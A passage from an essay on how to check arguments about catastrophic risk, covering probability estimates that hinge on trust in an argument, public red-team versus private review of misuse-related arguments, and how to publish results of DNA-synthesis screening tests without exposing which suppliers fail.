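or 5 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that Mueller is wrong. A reader who trusts him much more could put that possibility at one in a thousand, and the answer would be about 1 in 2,000. Either way, the result depends on how far the reader trusts the argument, and the figure of one in 3.5 billion has almost no effect.

### Testing an argument in public

Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to demonstrate a danger while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment. Physicists can do this openly because nobody can use a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument to hurt anyone, so Tegmark and Bostrom published their version of it. But describing a flaw in an argument about misuse may amount to describing how to cause the harm, in which case the most useful criticism is also the most dangerous to publish.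 Even a sound argument can do damage if attackers learn from it which obstacle to work on.

Secrecy causes problems too. If critics keep the flaws they find to themselves, readers see only the reassuring side of the debate, and the argument looks stronger than it is. Alarming claims can also go unchecked, because nobody else can examine evidence that its owner considers too dangerous to show. The evaluation of the Nth Country Experiment illustrates both problems, because it was censored and outsiders still can't check it.

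Researchers can avoid some of the danger by testing one premise at a time with harmless substitutes, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial. Reviewers with access to sensitive material can examine an argument in private, then publish their names, their conclusion and how much they disagreed. Readers would have to trust them on the details, so it would help if the reviewers had nothing to gain from either conclusion.

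Authorised testers can test a maintained barrier directly, as NIST will do for DNA screening under the new American policy. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests by 2030. They also want "strategic ambiguity", which means that published information should leave an attacker unsure which supplier might let an order through. A public ranking would shame careless suppliers into improving, but it would remove that ambiguity. Testers could instead publish the overall pass rate and give each supplier its own result in private. The public could then see whether screening was improving without learning which suppliers had failed.
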